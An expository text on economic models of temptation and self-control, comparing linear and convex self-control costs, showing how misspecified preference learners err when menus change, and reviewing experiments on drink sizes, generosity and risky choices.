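More purchases in the same pattern do not correct the learner's error. If the drinker repeats her four purchases a thousand times, the probability of the whole record is the earlier product raised to the thousandth power. The same scores maximise it, so the medium's lead stays at 0.94. The usual margin of error around that figure shrinks as the record grows, so the mistaken estimate appears more certain.

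This is an instance of a general fact about maximum likelihood, the method of choosing whichever parameters make the data most probable. Lecture notes from Stanford give a short derivation. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f the model's. The average log-probability that the model assigns to the data is

E[log f] = E[log g] − KL(g‖f),

where KL(g‖f) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly f approximates g. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so the parameters with the highest average log-probability are those with the smallest divergence. As the data accumulate, the estimate settles on them. For the exact conditions, the notes refer to Halbert White's 1982 article on misspecified models, those that can't match the true distribution whatever their parameters. In a review of a later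 monograph by White, Shalizi explains that the most we can ask of such a model is that it converge to the best approximation to the truth.

"Best" here means best at predicting purchases, averaged over the menus in the data. Because the drinker always makes the same purchase from a given menu, the divergence for each menu is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to that purchase. The calculation doesn't use her commitment utilities, so the model that best predicts her purchases may be a poor approximation to what she values.

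A Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each possible set of parameters and updates it as data come in, has the same difficulty. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, its beliefs eventually become confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the values initially treated as possible, and the actual distribution of the data. The set may contain more than one point, and the beliefs need not converge to any one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that beliefs also concentrate near the points of least divergence in much more flexible models, again under certain conditions. If the drinker's learner starts out certain that her costs are linear, it will continue to assign zero probability to curved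 costs however many purchases it observes.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the prediction for Bradley–Terry models on artificial data. They trained a small neural network to score 16 items, using comparisons that followed the Bradley–Terry model in one case and departed from it in the other. They chose the departure so that the best-fitting scores were the same in both cases. With 128 comparisons, the network's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points in the first case and 10.2 in the second. With 131,072, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6 points. Yet the network's scores were at least as close to the best-fitting scores in the second case as in the first. Most of the remaining error in the second case therefore came from the best-fitting scores, which can't reproduce the true probabilities however accurately the network learns them.

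### Learning from values reported in advance

A learner could instead ask the drinker beforehand how much she values different menus. She values the small alone at 13, the medium alone at 7 and the large alone at 2. These are her commitment utilities. She values the small and medium together at 9, and the medium and large together at 3. In each of these pairs, she expects to choose the smaller drink, and adding the larger one lowers the menu's value by 4.

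If the learner also has her temptation utilities, it can divide each loss of 4 by the gap of 2 to get κ = 2. This menu-fitted learner reproduces all five reports exactly, and all its commitment utilities are correct, but this does not confirm that her costs are linear.

The learner makes its mistake when it adds the two losses together. The small is two steps below the large, so at a constant rate the learner calculates a self-control cost of 4 + 4 = 8, but the true cost is 16. On the full menu, it therefore calculates a net value of 13 − 8 = 5 for the small, compared with 3 for the medium and 2 for the large. It predicts that she will buy the small, but she buys the medium.

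The menu-fitted learner overrates her self-control when the temptation is strong and underrates it when the temptation is weak. Its straight line meets her cost curve at a gap of 2, the only gap in its data. For a gap of 1, it predicts a cost of 2, while the true cost is 1.

Asking the drinker about a menu with just the small and the large would reveal a problem with the learner's model. She would value this menu at 2, because she knows she would give in, but the learner predicts 5. The learner can match her answer only if the cost of resisting a gap of 4 is at least 11, which requires κ to be at least 2.75, but her other answers require κ to be 2.

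Even this answer wouldn't tell the learner that the true cost is 16. Since she gives in, she would value the menu at 2 for any cost of 11 or more. Noor and Takeoka prove that a person's rankings of menus determine the shape of her cost curve only over the range of gaps she sometimes resists.

The question also works only if she can predict her own behaviour. A drinker who wrongly expected to choose the small might value the pair at 5, and her answers would then fit the linear learner's model even though her purchases wouldn't.

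Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, found that many people predict their own self-control well, at least in a laboratory. Her subjects did a tedious task for pay and were tempted to give up some of the money to read a sensational story. Before starting, they ranked three arrangements: having no access to the story, having the choice, and receiving the story for certain. Between 23 and 36 percent, depending on how strict the criteria were, ranked them in that order, as someone would who expects to resist, but with effort. Toussaert then assigned the arrangements partly at random, so some people who wanted no access faced the choice anyway. Only one subject with this ranking read the story, compared with over 20 percent of the others who had the choice.

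People who expected to give in some of the time could also have given this ranking. Toussaert therefore asked subjects to predict what they would do, and nearly all of those with this ranking said they would resist. But the experiment had only one temptation, so a learner using these rankings would be in the same position as the menu-fitted learner before the extra question. It could learn that resisting the story was costly, but not whether resisting something twice as tempting would cost twice as much.

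Now suppose the menu-fitted learner observes the drinker buying the medium from the full menu. Its choice scores are 15 for the small, 13 for the medium and 12 for the large. If it raises κ to 3, the medium ties with the small, but the large scores higher than both. If it keeps κ at 2 and her valuation of the small unchanged, it must raise the medium's commitment utility from 7 to at least 9. This contradicts what she told it about the medium, which she bought only because choosing the small took too much self-control.

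This correction is four times the half-unit the learner needed when it could also fit κ. The reports fix κ at a rate that is accurate for one-step temptations but far too low for two-step ones, so the learner must change the medium's value more to make up the difference. It could instead lower the small's value from 13 to 11, but that would contradict another of her reports. A designer who trusted the reports more than the purchase might dismiss the purchase as a slip. The values would then stay correct, but the learner would keep predicting the small while she kept buying the medium.

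### When the error is small

The menu-fitted learner would do well if the drinker's costs were only slightly convex. A gap of 2 costs her 4 units and a gap of 4 costs her 16, whereas linear costs would put the second figure at 8. If that figure were anywhere from 8 up to 10, she would still buy the small from the full menu, and the learner would correctly predict her purchases from all four menus. It would overestimate the value of the full menu, and of the small and large pair, by less than 2 units. Convex costs therefore lead to a wrong prediction only if the second step costs enough more than the first to cancel the small's lead.

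A narrow range of gaps has a similar effect, since a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. A line that starts at zero and meets r² at a gap of 4 is 4 units too high at a gap of 2. If the largest gap on any menu were 1, a line from zero that met the curve there would be off by at most a quarter of a unit, which is too little to affect a choice between drinks whose commitment utilities differ by 5 or more. An estimate like that of Kovacs and colleagues is therefore probably most reliable for households whose temptations are about as strong as those in the data. It is less reliable for a household that has just received a large inheritance, if resisting the urge to spend gets harder at an increasing rate.

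The learner can also predict well on the kinds of menus it learned from. Suppose the shop never runs out of large cups, so the large is always the most tempting drink on offer. Each drink then has the same gap on every menu, and therefore the same net value, which is −3 for the small, 3 for the medium and 2 for the large. A learner that uses these net values as choice scores correctly predicts her purchases from all three menus that include the large. If it has her temptation utilities, it can do equally well with the choice-fitted learner's values of 13, 8 and 2, provided it raises κ from 2.7 to 2.8.

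Pukdee and colleagues recommend something similar for pairwise data, favouring comparisons that cover the differences the model will have to judge later. That may be enough for a shop that only wants to know how many cups of each size to order. But the shop would learn little from its accurate forecasts about what the drinker values. The first set of scores puts the small last, and the second overrates the medium by a unit, yet both give the same predictions for every menu the shop offers.

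## What the learner gets wrong when options are added or removed

The shop can rely on its forecasts only while its menu stays the same. If it considers dropping the large to help customers drink less, or adding an extra-large to sell more, it needs to know what the drinker would buy from the new menu and whether she would be better off.

"Better off" here means that the new menu has a higher value, so she would pick it over the old one if she could choose in advance. Gul and Pesendorfer contrast this measure with the economist Robert Strotz's older approach, which treats a tempted person as a series of selves with different preferences. In Strotz's model, a change is a clear improvement only if every self gains, so removing an option never counts as one. Gul and Pesendorfer's person has one set of preferences throughout, so removing an unwanted temptation can make her unambiguously better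 off.

### What an unchosen option can do

Under linear costs, an unchosen option can lower the chooser's welfare but never changes her choice among the other options. If it is the most tempting option on the menu, it lowers her welfare by κ times the amount it adds to the highest temptation utility.

Under convex self-control costs, adding a new temptation can make a shopper switch between two existing options. It raises the cost most for the least tempting options, which were already furthest from the most tempting one, so any such switch is to the more tempting of the two. If the shop removes a tempting option that she wasn't buying, any switch is to the less tempting one.

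An unchosen option can't make her better off in either model, because she could have bought the same thing from the smaller menu with a gap no wider. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) mention possible exceptions in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* but set them aside. For example, a very unappealing dessert might help a dieter concentrate on the healthy dishes, or a long list of fattening dishes might leave her so torn between them that she sticks to her diet.

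### Three changes to the drinker's menu

The table compares the drinker with the two linear learners from the previous section. The choice-fitted learner has κ = 2.7 and overrates the medium by one unit. The menu-fitted learner has κ = 2 and the correct commitment utilities. The extra-large has a commitment utility of −2 and a temptation utility of 6, and both learners use these values. Each cell shows the purchase, the value of the menu and, in brackets, the change from the original menu.

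| Menu | Drinker | Choice-fitted learner | Menu-fitted learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium, large | Medium, 3 | Medium, 2.6 | Small, 5 |
| Large removed | Small, 9 (+6) | Medium, 8 (+5.4) | Small, 9 (+4) |
| Medium removed | Large, 2 (−1) | Small, 2.2 (−0.4) | Small, 5 (0) |
| Extra-large added | Large, 1 (−2) | Medium, −0.1 (−2.7) | Small, 3 (−2) |

The drinker buys something different after every change. Only one of the learners' six predictions about the new menus is correct. The menu-fitted learner makes that prediction, that she will buy the small once the large is removed, but it also predicts the small for every other menu in the table.

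Their welfare estimates look much better. When the shop removes the large, the choice-fitted learner estimates a gain of 5.4, close to the true gain of 6. It attributes the whole gain to reduced effort, because it predicts that she will keep buying the medium without having to resist the large. In fact, she switches to the small, and resisting the medium takes the same effort, 4, as resisting the large did. Her whole gain comes from having a better drink, worth 13 to her instead of 7.

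When the shop adds the extra-large, the menu-fitted learner correctly predicts her loss of 2, but it attributes the loss to 2 more units of effort spent holding out for the small. She actually switches from the medium to the large, losing 5 units of commitment utility and saving 3 units of effort.

So if the shop surveyed its customers about how much a change had helped or hurt them, their answers could seem to confirm a model that was wrong about what they bought. The shop would find the mistake in its sales records. The mistake would also matter to a city that wanted people to drink less soda. The choice-fitted learner predicts that removing the large would not change what she drinks, so the city would see no reason to remove it.

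The close match depends on the numbers. In the earlier variant where she values the small at 18, removing the large would make her 11 units better off. A choice-fitted learner that raised the medium's value to 10, the minimum needed, would need a κ of 4 and would estimate a gain of 8.

### When removing the medium backfires

If the medium is removed while the large is still on sale, the drinker buys the large. The choice-fitted learner predicts that she will switch to the small. Removing the medium might seem helpful because she thinks it is a worse choice than the small, and it tempts her when the two are sold together.

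Her menu loses only one unit of value, because giving in to the large saves her the 4 units of effort she spent buying the medium. The change in what she drinks is more serious, because the commitment utility of her drink falls from 7 to 2, when the shop expected it to rise to 13.

Dekel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a dieter chooses among broccoli, low-fat frozen yogurt and ice cream. If ice cream has to be available, she may want the yogurt there too, to satisfy a craving for chocolate with something less fattening. Lipman and Pesendorfer use a small and a large dessert in their version, and call the small one "a valuable compromise option".

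The linear model rules this out for anyone who would choose the broccoli over the yogurt if those were the only two options. If she prefers a menu of broccoli and yogurt to one with yogurt alone, she must expect to choose the broccoli, so the broccoli has the higher choice score. She will then never choose the yogurt while broccoli is available, and adding the yogurt can only make the broccoli harder to choose. The drinker breaks this rule. She values the small and medium together at 9 and the medium alone at 7, but adding the medium to a menu of small and large raises its value from 2 to 3.

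The menu-fitted learner follows the rule, so it predicts no harm from removing the medium. It predicts no benefit either, because the large is the most tempting drink with or without the medium. The choice-fitted learner predicts a small loss, but only because it wrongly predicts she would choose the medium over the small even if the large were not on sale.

Uncertainty about temptation can also explain such a loss, without convex costs. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, costs are linear, but the dieter doesn't know in advance whether she will be tempted. The broccoli, yogurt and ice cream have commitment utilities of 6, 4 and 0 and temptation utilities of 0, 6 and 8, and each unit of the temptation gap lowers her utility by one unit. Half the time she feels no temptation and eats the broccoli, which is worth 6. The other half, she eats the yogurt if it is available, for a net value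 of 4 − 2 = 2, and otherwise gives in to the ice cream, for a net value of 0. On average, the menu is worth 4 with the yogurt and 3 without it. This dieter's choices vary from day to day, though, while the drinker buys the medium from the full menu every time.

The order in which the shop removes drinks also matters. Once the large is gone, removing the medium raises the menu's value from 9 to 13. But if a shop that wants to sell only small drinks removes the medium first, she is worse off until it removes the large, a temporary loss that the menu-fitted learner does not predict.

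The menu-fitted learner is also wrong about what happens if the shop drops the small from the full menu. It infers that she is buying the small, so it predicts that she will switch to the medium and lose 2 units. She is already buying the medium, and the small is the least tempting drink, so removing it changes nothing. The small is useful to her only when the large is gone.

### A learner with one score per drink

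Both of these learners at least estimated how much each drink tempted her. The logit learner that used only her purchases had just one score for each drink. The medium's score was 0.94 higher than the other two, which were equal.

If the shop treats those scores as values, it will conclude that the full menu is worth only as much as its best drink, the medium. It will therefore expect no benefit from removing the large, although that is the most helpful single removal it could make.

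The result is worse if the shop also treats the randomness in the logit model as real variation in what she wants from day to day. The expected value of the best drink on a menu is then the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores, plus a constant, so removing any drink lowers it. With scores of 0 for the small, 0.94 for the medium and 0 for the large, removing the large reduces the logarithm from about 1.52 to 1.27, and the learner estimates a loss of 0.25. It estimates the same loss for removing the small, which has the same score.

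This problem would remain even if her costs were linear, because a single score can't distinguish someone like Ben, who was tempted by the burger, from Ana, who simply liked it.

### Selling the compromise

A firm that understands the drinker's behaviour could add tempting offers on purpose. Economists had already studied contracts with two offers, a cheap one the customer plans to take and a more expensive one he ends up taking. Masatlioglu and colleagues show in their willpower paper that a firm can often earn more by adding a third offer that nobody takes.

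In Masatlioglu and colleagues' model, a customer signs a contract that lists several products with their prices, and picks one later. When he signs, he expects to choose the product with the highest commitment utility minus price. He doesn't realise that temptation will affect his choice, but the firm does. They also assume that every extra dollar on the price makes a product one dollar less tempting. They concede that this is restrictive, but it keeps the model simple enough to solve.

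Suppose the firm rents out cars, and a customer's utilities, in dollars, are as follows. The figures are a new example.

| Car | Commitment utility (u) | Temptation utility (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 40 | 40 |
| Mid-size | 45 | 81 |
| Luxury | 50 | 100 |

A customer who could foresee his own choices would never pay more than $45 for the mid-size. Suppose another customer can't foresee his choices and has a willpower stock of 20, meaning he can resist a temptation gap of at most 20 after subtracting prices.

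With two offers, the firm can list the economy car at $40 and the mid-size at $61. The customer signs because he plans to take the economy car, which is worth exactly what it costs. At the counter, temptation utility minus price is 40 − 40 = 0 for the economy car and 81 − 61 = 20 for the mid-size. The gap of 20 just reaches his limit, so he takes the mid-size. If the mid-size were priced any higher, it would tempt him less and he could choose the economy car.

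Now the firm adds the luxury car at $80, which also has a temptation utility of 20 after subtracting its price. That is enough by itself to stop him from choosing the economy car. The mid-size no longer has to be so tempting, so the firm can raise its price to $75. The gap in temptation utility between the mid-size and the luxury car is then 14, which is within his limit. He would lose $30 on either car, since he values the mid-size at $45 and the luxury at $50. The firm can settle these ties by taking a few cents off the luxury price and slightly more off the mid-size price. He then pays almost $75 for a car he values at $45.

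Masatlioglu and colleagues call this a compromising contract. The economy car is the bait that persuades the consumer to sign, the luxury car stops him from choosing the economy car, and the mid-size is the compromise that the firm sells. The firm's best bait is the product whose temptation utility exceeds its commitment utility by the least, priced at its commitment utility. In the luxury car's role, the firm does best to use the product with the largest excess, priced so that choosing the bait would take slightly more willpower than the consumer has.

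More willpower doesn't always lower the price a customer pays. If the firm keeps selling the mid-size, a customer with a willpower stock of 10 pays $81, the same as one with no willpower. The price starts to fall only when his stock exceeds 14, the difference in excess temptation between the luxury and mid-size cars. Above 50, the firm can no longer profit from making the economy car require more willpower than he has, and he pays no more than a car is worth to him, even though he is still naive.

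He signs the same contract even if he knows his willpower is limited but slightly overestimates it. The luxury price puts the economy car only just beyond his limit, so he still believes he will be able to take it.

### The same contract with convex costs

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), in *Contract Design with Costly Convex Self-Control*, solve the same problem for a naive customer with convex self-control costs. They find that three offers always earn the firm more than one or two, even without a hard limit on willpower.

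The cars are the same and the cost is r²/25. The firm now charges $40 for the economy car, $66 for the mid-size and $75 for the luxury car.

| Car | u minus price | Temptation gap | Self-control cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0 | 25 | 25 | −25 |
| Mid-size | −21 | 10 | 4 | −25 |
| Luxury | −25 | 0 | 0 | −25 |

The customer is indifferent among all three. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that this is always true of the best compromising contract under convex costs. Taking a few cents off the right prices again makes him choose the mid-size. Without the luxury car, the firm could charge at most $61 for the mid-size, so offering the luxury car earns the firm $5 more per rental even though nobody rents it.

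Under a linear cost, adding the luxury car would not raise the firm's revenue. At a rate of 0.8 per unit of the gap, for example, the firm could charge $61 for the mid-size with or without the luxury car. Masatlioglu and colleagues also consider a cost that rises at one constant rate up to a certain gap and at a higher rate beyond it. They show that a third offer then raises revenue only if it can push the customer into the higher-rate range.

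What the firm sells also depends on the customer's kind of self-control. If he has a fixed stock of willpower, the firm may sell him the car whose value to him exceeds its production cost by the most, and overcharge him for it. If his self-control costs are convex, temptation always influences his choice, and the firm always does best to sell him a more tempting car than that one. He then overpays for a car whose value to him exceeds its production cost by less.

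These results don't show that firms set their prices this way. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that rental companies often offer several upgrades when a customer collects a car, but a company would also do that if some customers simply wanted better cars than others. Their papers contain no sales data that could distinguish between the two explanations.

### What an audit would record

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the rental firm is overcharging, and estimates what the firm's customers value using a learner that assumes linear self-control costs. The customer's self-control cost is actually convex, r²/25, and the records show that he chose the mid-size at $66 over the economy car at $40 and the luxury car at $75. The learner knows every utility in the example except the mid-size's commitment utility, which it estimates as û.

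For a person with linear costs to choose the mid-size, its choice score after prices must be at least as high as those of the economy and luxury cars. This requires

û − 66 + 15κ ≥ 0 and û − 66 + 15κ ≥ −25 + 25κ.

The lowest û that satisfies both conditions is 51, when κ = 1. The true value is 45, so the audit overstates the upgrade's value to the customer by at least $6. If the learner had already estimated κ at 0.8 from contracts that offered only the economy and mid-size cars, û would have to be at least 54. If it ignored temptation, û would have to be at least 66, and the regulator would conclude that the customer got his money's worth. In fact, he paid $21 more than the car was worth to him, and resisting the luxury car cost him the equivalent of another $4.

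A regulator relying on the linear learner would also have little reason to investigate the luxury car, since nobody rents it. But if the firm withdrew it and left the other prices alone, this customer would take the economy car. He would still have to resist the mid-size, so his net value would be −9, compared with −21 if he rented the mid-size. He would be 16 units better off than under the three-car contract.

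Booking records would help a little. If he reserved the economy car in advance, the regulator would know that he valued the mid-size at less than its $66 price, so the learner's model would have to include temptation. But an estimate of 51 with κ = 1 would still fit both the reservation and the rental. To rule out that estimate, the regulator would need to find out that he values the mid-size at only $45. No single κ would then explain the rental, because the mid-size would beat the economy car only if κ were at least 1.4 and beat the luxury only if κ were at most 0.4. The regulator could instead have the firm withdraw the luxury car for some of its customers and see whether they still took the upgrade.

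## Evidence that unchosen temptations change what people choose

Sharpe, Staelin and Huber (2008) ran a similar test with soft drinks in *Using Extremeness Aversion to Fight Obesity*. They took the largest size off the menu and recorded whether people still chose the second largest. They asked 304 American adults who ate fast food at least once a month to imagine a road trip with nine stops and pick a meal at each from a menu with prices. The drinks came in up to five sizes, from 12 to 44 ounces, and the available sizes changed between stops.

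Of the people who chose 32 ounces when a 44-ounce drink was available, 28 percent chose 21 ounces when the 44-ounce drink was not. These people behaved like the drinker, with 21, 32 and 44 ounces as the small, medium and large. Both menus included the 21- and 32-ounce drinks, so someone with linear self-control costs who preferred 32 ounces to 21 with the 44-ounce drink available should also have preferred it without the 44-ounce drink.

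### How much of the switching is noise

When the adults saw the same sizes at the same prices twice, they made the same choice only 77 percent of the time. Those who had chosen a large drink were especially likely to choose a smaller one next time, since an unusually big order is often a one-off. People who had chosen 32 ounces chose 3.4 ounces less on average from the same menu on another occasion. So some of the 28 percent would probably have switched even if the menu had stayed the same.

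Sharpe and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each change in the menu with pairs of stops where the menu hadn't changed. The table shows the corrected average change in how much people chose. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction.

| Change to the menu | People who had chosen | Change in ounces | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 oz removed | 32 oz | −2.58 | below 0.03 |
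| 44 oz added | 21 oz | +1.05 | 0.13 |
| 12 oz removed | 16 oz | +1.33 | below 0.025 |
| 12 oz added | 21 oz | −1.49 | below 0.06 |

The first two rows test the drinker's pattern in opposite directions. The fall of 2.58 ounces would result if 23 percent of the people who had chosen 32 ounces moved down one size, beyond those who would have done so anyway. The rise of 1.05 ounces corresponds to about 10 percent moving up from 21 to 32 ounces, but it could easily be due to chance.

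Sharpe and colleagues also compared two logit models of the adults' choices. One gave each size a fixed value for each person, as a linear learner would, and the other let a size gain or lose value when it was the smallest or largest on the menu. The second model better predicted choices that weren't used to fit the models, getting 68 percent of them right. Assuming that each person would repeat their earlier choice from the same menu would have been right only 77 percent of the time. This is good evidence that scores vary with the menu, but the model adjusts for both ends, so its success doesn't depend only on the effect of the 44-ounce drink.

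The adults didn't buy or drink anything. To check that imagined orders were realistic, Sharpe and colleagues had earlier asked 152 students to imagine a similar trip, then given them money for a real McDonald's lunch about a week later. The real orders closely matched the imagined ones. For example, when the menu offered 16, 21 and 32 ounce drinks, 61 percent of the drinks chosen were the smallest size in both the imagined and the real orders.

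The students' real orders don't show the drinker's pattern, though. Without the 44-ounce size, 8 percent of drink buyers chose 32 ounces. With it, 5 percent chose 32 and 3 percent chose 44, so the two largest sizes still totaled 8 percent. If adding the 44-ounce drink had led people to switch from 21 ounces to a larger size, that total should have risen. But only about 50 students ordered from each menu, so 8 percent is about four people.

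### The effect of a smaller drink

The 12-ounce results are a problem for convex costs. Of the 102 adults who chose 16 ounces when a 12-ounce drink was available, 23 percent chose 21 ounces when it wasn't. If larger drinks are more tempting, the 12-ounce drink is the least tempting on the menu, so removing it shouldn't change anyone's choice among the others.

Sharpe and colleagues attribute the switches at both ends to a dislike of extreme sizes, not to self-control. Borah and Garg attribute them to self-control, but they needed a new model to explain both, in which a healthier option raises the chooser's standards and an unhealthier one lowers them. Whatever makes people switch when the 12-ounce drink is added or removed could also cause some of the switching at the other end.

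Diet drinkers' choices raise a further doubt. They chose about one ounce more than other people, and this difference did not vary significantly with the sizes on offer. If people moved up a size because they were struggling to limit calories, menu changes should have affected diet drinkers less. Some people may want to limit diet drinks too, but Sharpe and colleagues didn't ask participants which size they thought they should choose.

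### A temptation that few people took

Adding a tempting option also changed people's choices in an experiment on generosity by the economist John List, which Noor and Takeoka describe. Participants called dictators each had $10 and could give up to $5 to a recipient who had $5. They gave $1 on average. When dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, few did, but far fewer gave anything than when they could only give, and the average gift fell to zero.

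Convex costs could explain this. Suppose a dictator thinks she should give but is tempted to be selfish, and each dollar she ends up with adds one unit of temptation utility. On the first menu, the most tempting option is to keep all $10, so giving $1 leaves her 1 unit below the most tempting option. On the second, the most tempting option is to take $1, so giving nothing leaves a gap of 1 unit and giving $1 leaves a gap of 2.

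If her self-control cost is r², the cost of giving $1 is 1 unit higher than that of giving nothing on the first menu, but 3 units higher on the second. If she values the gift at 2 units, she will therefore give $1 on the first menu but not on the second. If she also thinks taking the recipient's dollar would be more than 1 unit worse than giving nothing, she will give nothing on the second menu, as a compromise between giving $1 and taking $1. With a linear cost, the difference between giving $1 and giving nothing would be κ on both menus, so adding the option to take $1 couldn't make her switch from giving $1 to giving nothing.

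Noor and Takeoka use the experiment to support their other model, in which a stronger temptation raises the cost of resisting each unit. That model explains the fall in giving equally well. Dictators may also have felt less obliged to give once they saw that not taking was already a kindness. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the averages, or work out how many individuals would have switched.

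### Why two-option menus can't reveal the shape

In *Does the magnitude of relative calorie distance affect food consumption?*, Huseynov, Palma and Ahmad (2021) varied the strength of temptation more systematically, but with only two options at a time. In a laboratory, 216 students made 40 choices between a regular snack and a lower-calorie version of it, such as ordinary and reduced-fat Oreos. In a restaurant, 112 people made 86 choices between similar meals with different ingredients or side dishes. Participants knew they would have to eat their choice from one randomly selected round.

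Huseynov and colleagues measured the temptation gap by the difference in calories. Each additional 100 calories of difference reduced the probability of choosing the lower-calorie option by about 3 percentage points in the laboratory and 2 in the restaurant. They interpret this as a sign that temptation is harder to resist when the gap is larger.

A linear cost predicts the same thing. With two options, a person chooses the lighter one if its lead in commitment utility exceeds the cost of resisting the other. Suppose the lead is 6 and each unit of the gap adds 2 to the cost. The person resists when the gap is 2, because the cost is 4, but gives in when the gap is 4, because the cost is 8. Any cost that rises with the gap would make people give in more often as the gap widens.

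Huseynov and colleagues estimated one average effect per 100 calories in each setting, so their results don't show whether each additional 100 calories had a larger effect than the last. Even a growing effect wouldn't settle the shape of the self-control cost, because a logit model with a linear cost can produce the same pattern. In that model, as the calorie gap widens, the predicted probability of resisting falls slowly at first, then fastest around 50 percent.

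The effect was no larger in the restaurant, where the average difference was 436 calories, than in the laboratory, where it was 47. This is at most weak evidence against convex costs, because the foods and people were different. A bigger calorie difference also gives anyone watching their weight a stronger reason to choose the lighter meal, which would offset some of the added temptation.

Calories are a weak measure of temptation. In the laboratory, participants rated how much each snack tempted them on a nine-point scale. Each extra 100 calories of difference between two snacks went with only about 0.2 points more difference in their ratings, and the calorie difference explained less than 1 percent of the variation. The calorie difference also mattered mainly to students who had not been thinking about calories. Each extra 100 calories reduced the probability of choosing the lighter snack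 by 10 percentage points among students who saw no calorie information, but the effect disappeared among those who had to type in the calorie counts before choosing.

Some evidence even suggests that an indulgent food can help people resist temptation. In *Indulgent Foods Can Paradoxically Promote Disciplined Dietary Choices* (2019), 79 people chose between two foods. In some rounds, they also had a fixed chance of receiving a third food whatever they chose. When the third food was indulgent, they made disciplined choices more than twice as often. They also looked more at the healthier foods. The proposed explanation is that an indulgent food changes how healthy and tasty the others seem.

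This doesn't directly contradict convex costs, because participants couldn't choose the third food and so didn't have to resist it. Its temptation utility adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't change the gap between them. But if perception changes in a similar way when people can choose the indulgent food, that change would work against the effect that convex costs predict. A shop that added a large cup might then see little change in what people bought.

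### Paying to avoid a temptation

Other experiments measure self-control costs more directly, by asking people which menus they would rather face. In Toussaert's experiment with the sensational story, 43 of the 120 subjects ranked the menus as if they expected to resist the story with effort. Of the 27 of them who faced the choice, 26 resisted. These results fit linear and convex costs equally well.

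Toussaert also found that 25 of the 43 would give up some money, or spend extra time on the tedious task, to have no access instead of the choice. On average, they would pay about 14 cents. For someone who would have resisted, that price is an estimate of the self-control cost at one temptation gap. A second, more tempting story would have given an estimate at another gap, but to work out the shape of the cost function from the two prices, Toussaert would also have needed to know how much more tempting that story was.

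Being able to read the story seems to have distracted people. Subjects had to watch a changing number and report it when prompted. Of those without access to the story, 52 percent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 percent of those who could read it. After Toussaert adjusted for differences in the subjects' preferences, the gap was about the same size but only marginally significant.

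Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, used similar methods and found that about half of participants were tempted by information they didn't want to see. Their choices and decision times suggested that resisting had a substantial cost. The study adds to the evidence that self-control is costly, but it does not test whether the cost is convex.

These methods rely on people reporting their preferences accurately. Half of Toussaert's subjects contradicted themselves at least once, either by ranking one menu above another and then refusing to pay anything for it, or by ranking two equally and then paying to get one of them. But 25 of the 60 fully consistent subjects still ranked the menus like someone who expects to resist temptation with effort, so the finding doesn't depend on the inconsistent subjects.

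Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, note recent evidence that some people who ask for fewer options do so by mistake. They planned to ask people about meals on a food-ordering platform, using rankings, prices and choices between pairs, and to repeat each set of questions to see whether the answers changed. Mistaken answers would be a problem for a learner like the menu-fitted one, which treated the drinker's reports as exact. If the reported values of two menus are each off by a unit, the estimated cost of resisting could be off by two. Such errors could easily hide a curve in the cost of resisting when that cost is as small as 14 cents.

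### Evidence from risky choices

The best evidence about the shape of the self-control cost comes from experiments that reduce people's chance of receiving what they chose. Keren and Roelofsma found that people became more willing to wait for a larger payment when each payment had only a 50 percent chance of being made. As explained earlier, a convex cost can account for this finding, but a linear cost can't.

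Their experiment also had a comparison in which both payments were far in the future. Reddinger (2025) reports the figures in *Temptation: Immediacy and certainty*.

| Timing of the two payments | Chose the earlier payment when both were certain | Chose the earlier payment when each had a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Now or in 4 weeks | 82% | 39% |
| In 26 or 30 weeks | 37% | 33% |

If only immediate money is tempting, nobody needs self-control to choose between payments in 26 and 30 weeks. The chance of being paid should then have little effect on that choice, and it had little. The coin toss also lowered the figure in the first row almost to the level of the second, as if it had removed most of the temptation. But the payments were hypothetical, and imagining $50 in one's hand may be less tempting than holding it.

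Reddinger tested the same idea with real work. Online workers in the United States and Canada had to count the zeros in hundreds of strings of digits, and could divide the job between one Wednesday and the next. They chose how to divide it on the Monday before the first Wednesday, and again on that Wednesday, when the work was about to begin. Each time, they chose a division for each of five exchange rates between work on the two days. In all, 180 people completed the experiment.

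A worker who puts off more of the job on Wednesday than she had planned on Monday shows present bias. Reddinger measures this bias with a factor that multiplies everything in the future, so 1 means no bias and lower numbers mean stronger bias. (Economists write this factor as β, but it is unrelated to the β in the logit formula.) The groups differed in how likely a Wednesday choice was to determine the worker's schedule.

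| What workers didn't know on Wednesday | Chance that a choice would count | Present-bias factor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which day's choices and which rate would count | 10% | 0.895 | 0.058 |
| Which rate would count | 20% | 0.775 | 0.128 |
| Which day's choices would count | 50% | 0.336 | 0.213 |
| Nothing | 100% | 0.281 | 0.190 |

Workers valued the future about 28 percent as much as the present when their choices were certain to count, and about 89 percent as much when each choice had a 10 percent chance of counting. The difference is statistically significant, but the estimate under certainty is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95 percent range from below zero to about 65 percent.

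Convex costs predict this for the same reason that the coin toss helped the drinker. If her choice between the small and the large counts with probability p, choosing the small gains her 11p in commitment utility at a self-control cost of 16p². She therefore resists the large when p is below 11/16, or about 69 percent. With a linear cost, p would not affect her choice.

People often value certainty for its own sake, which could explain these results without self-control. For example, someone may prefer a sure $3 to an 80 percent chance of $4, but prefer the $4 option when both chances are halved, to 50 percent for $3 and 40 percent for $4. Any delay creates some risk that a reward won't arrive, so only an immediate reward can be certain. A person who likes certainty would therefore seem impatient when the immediate reward was sure, and more patient once a coin toss had made both rewards risky.

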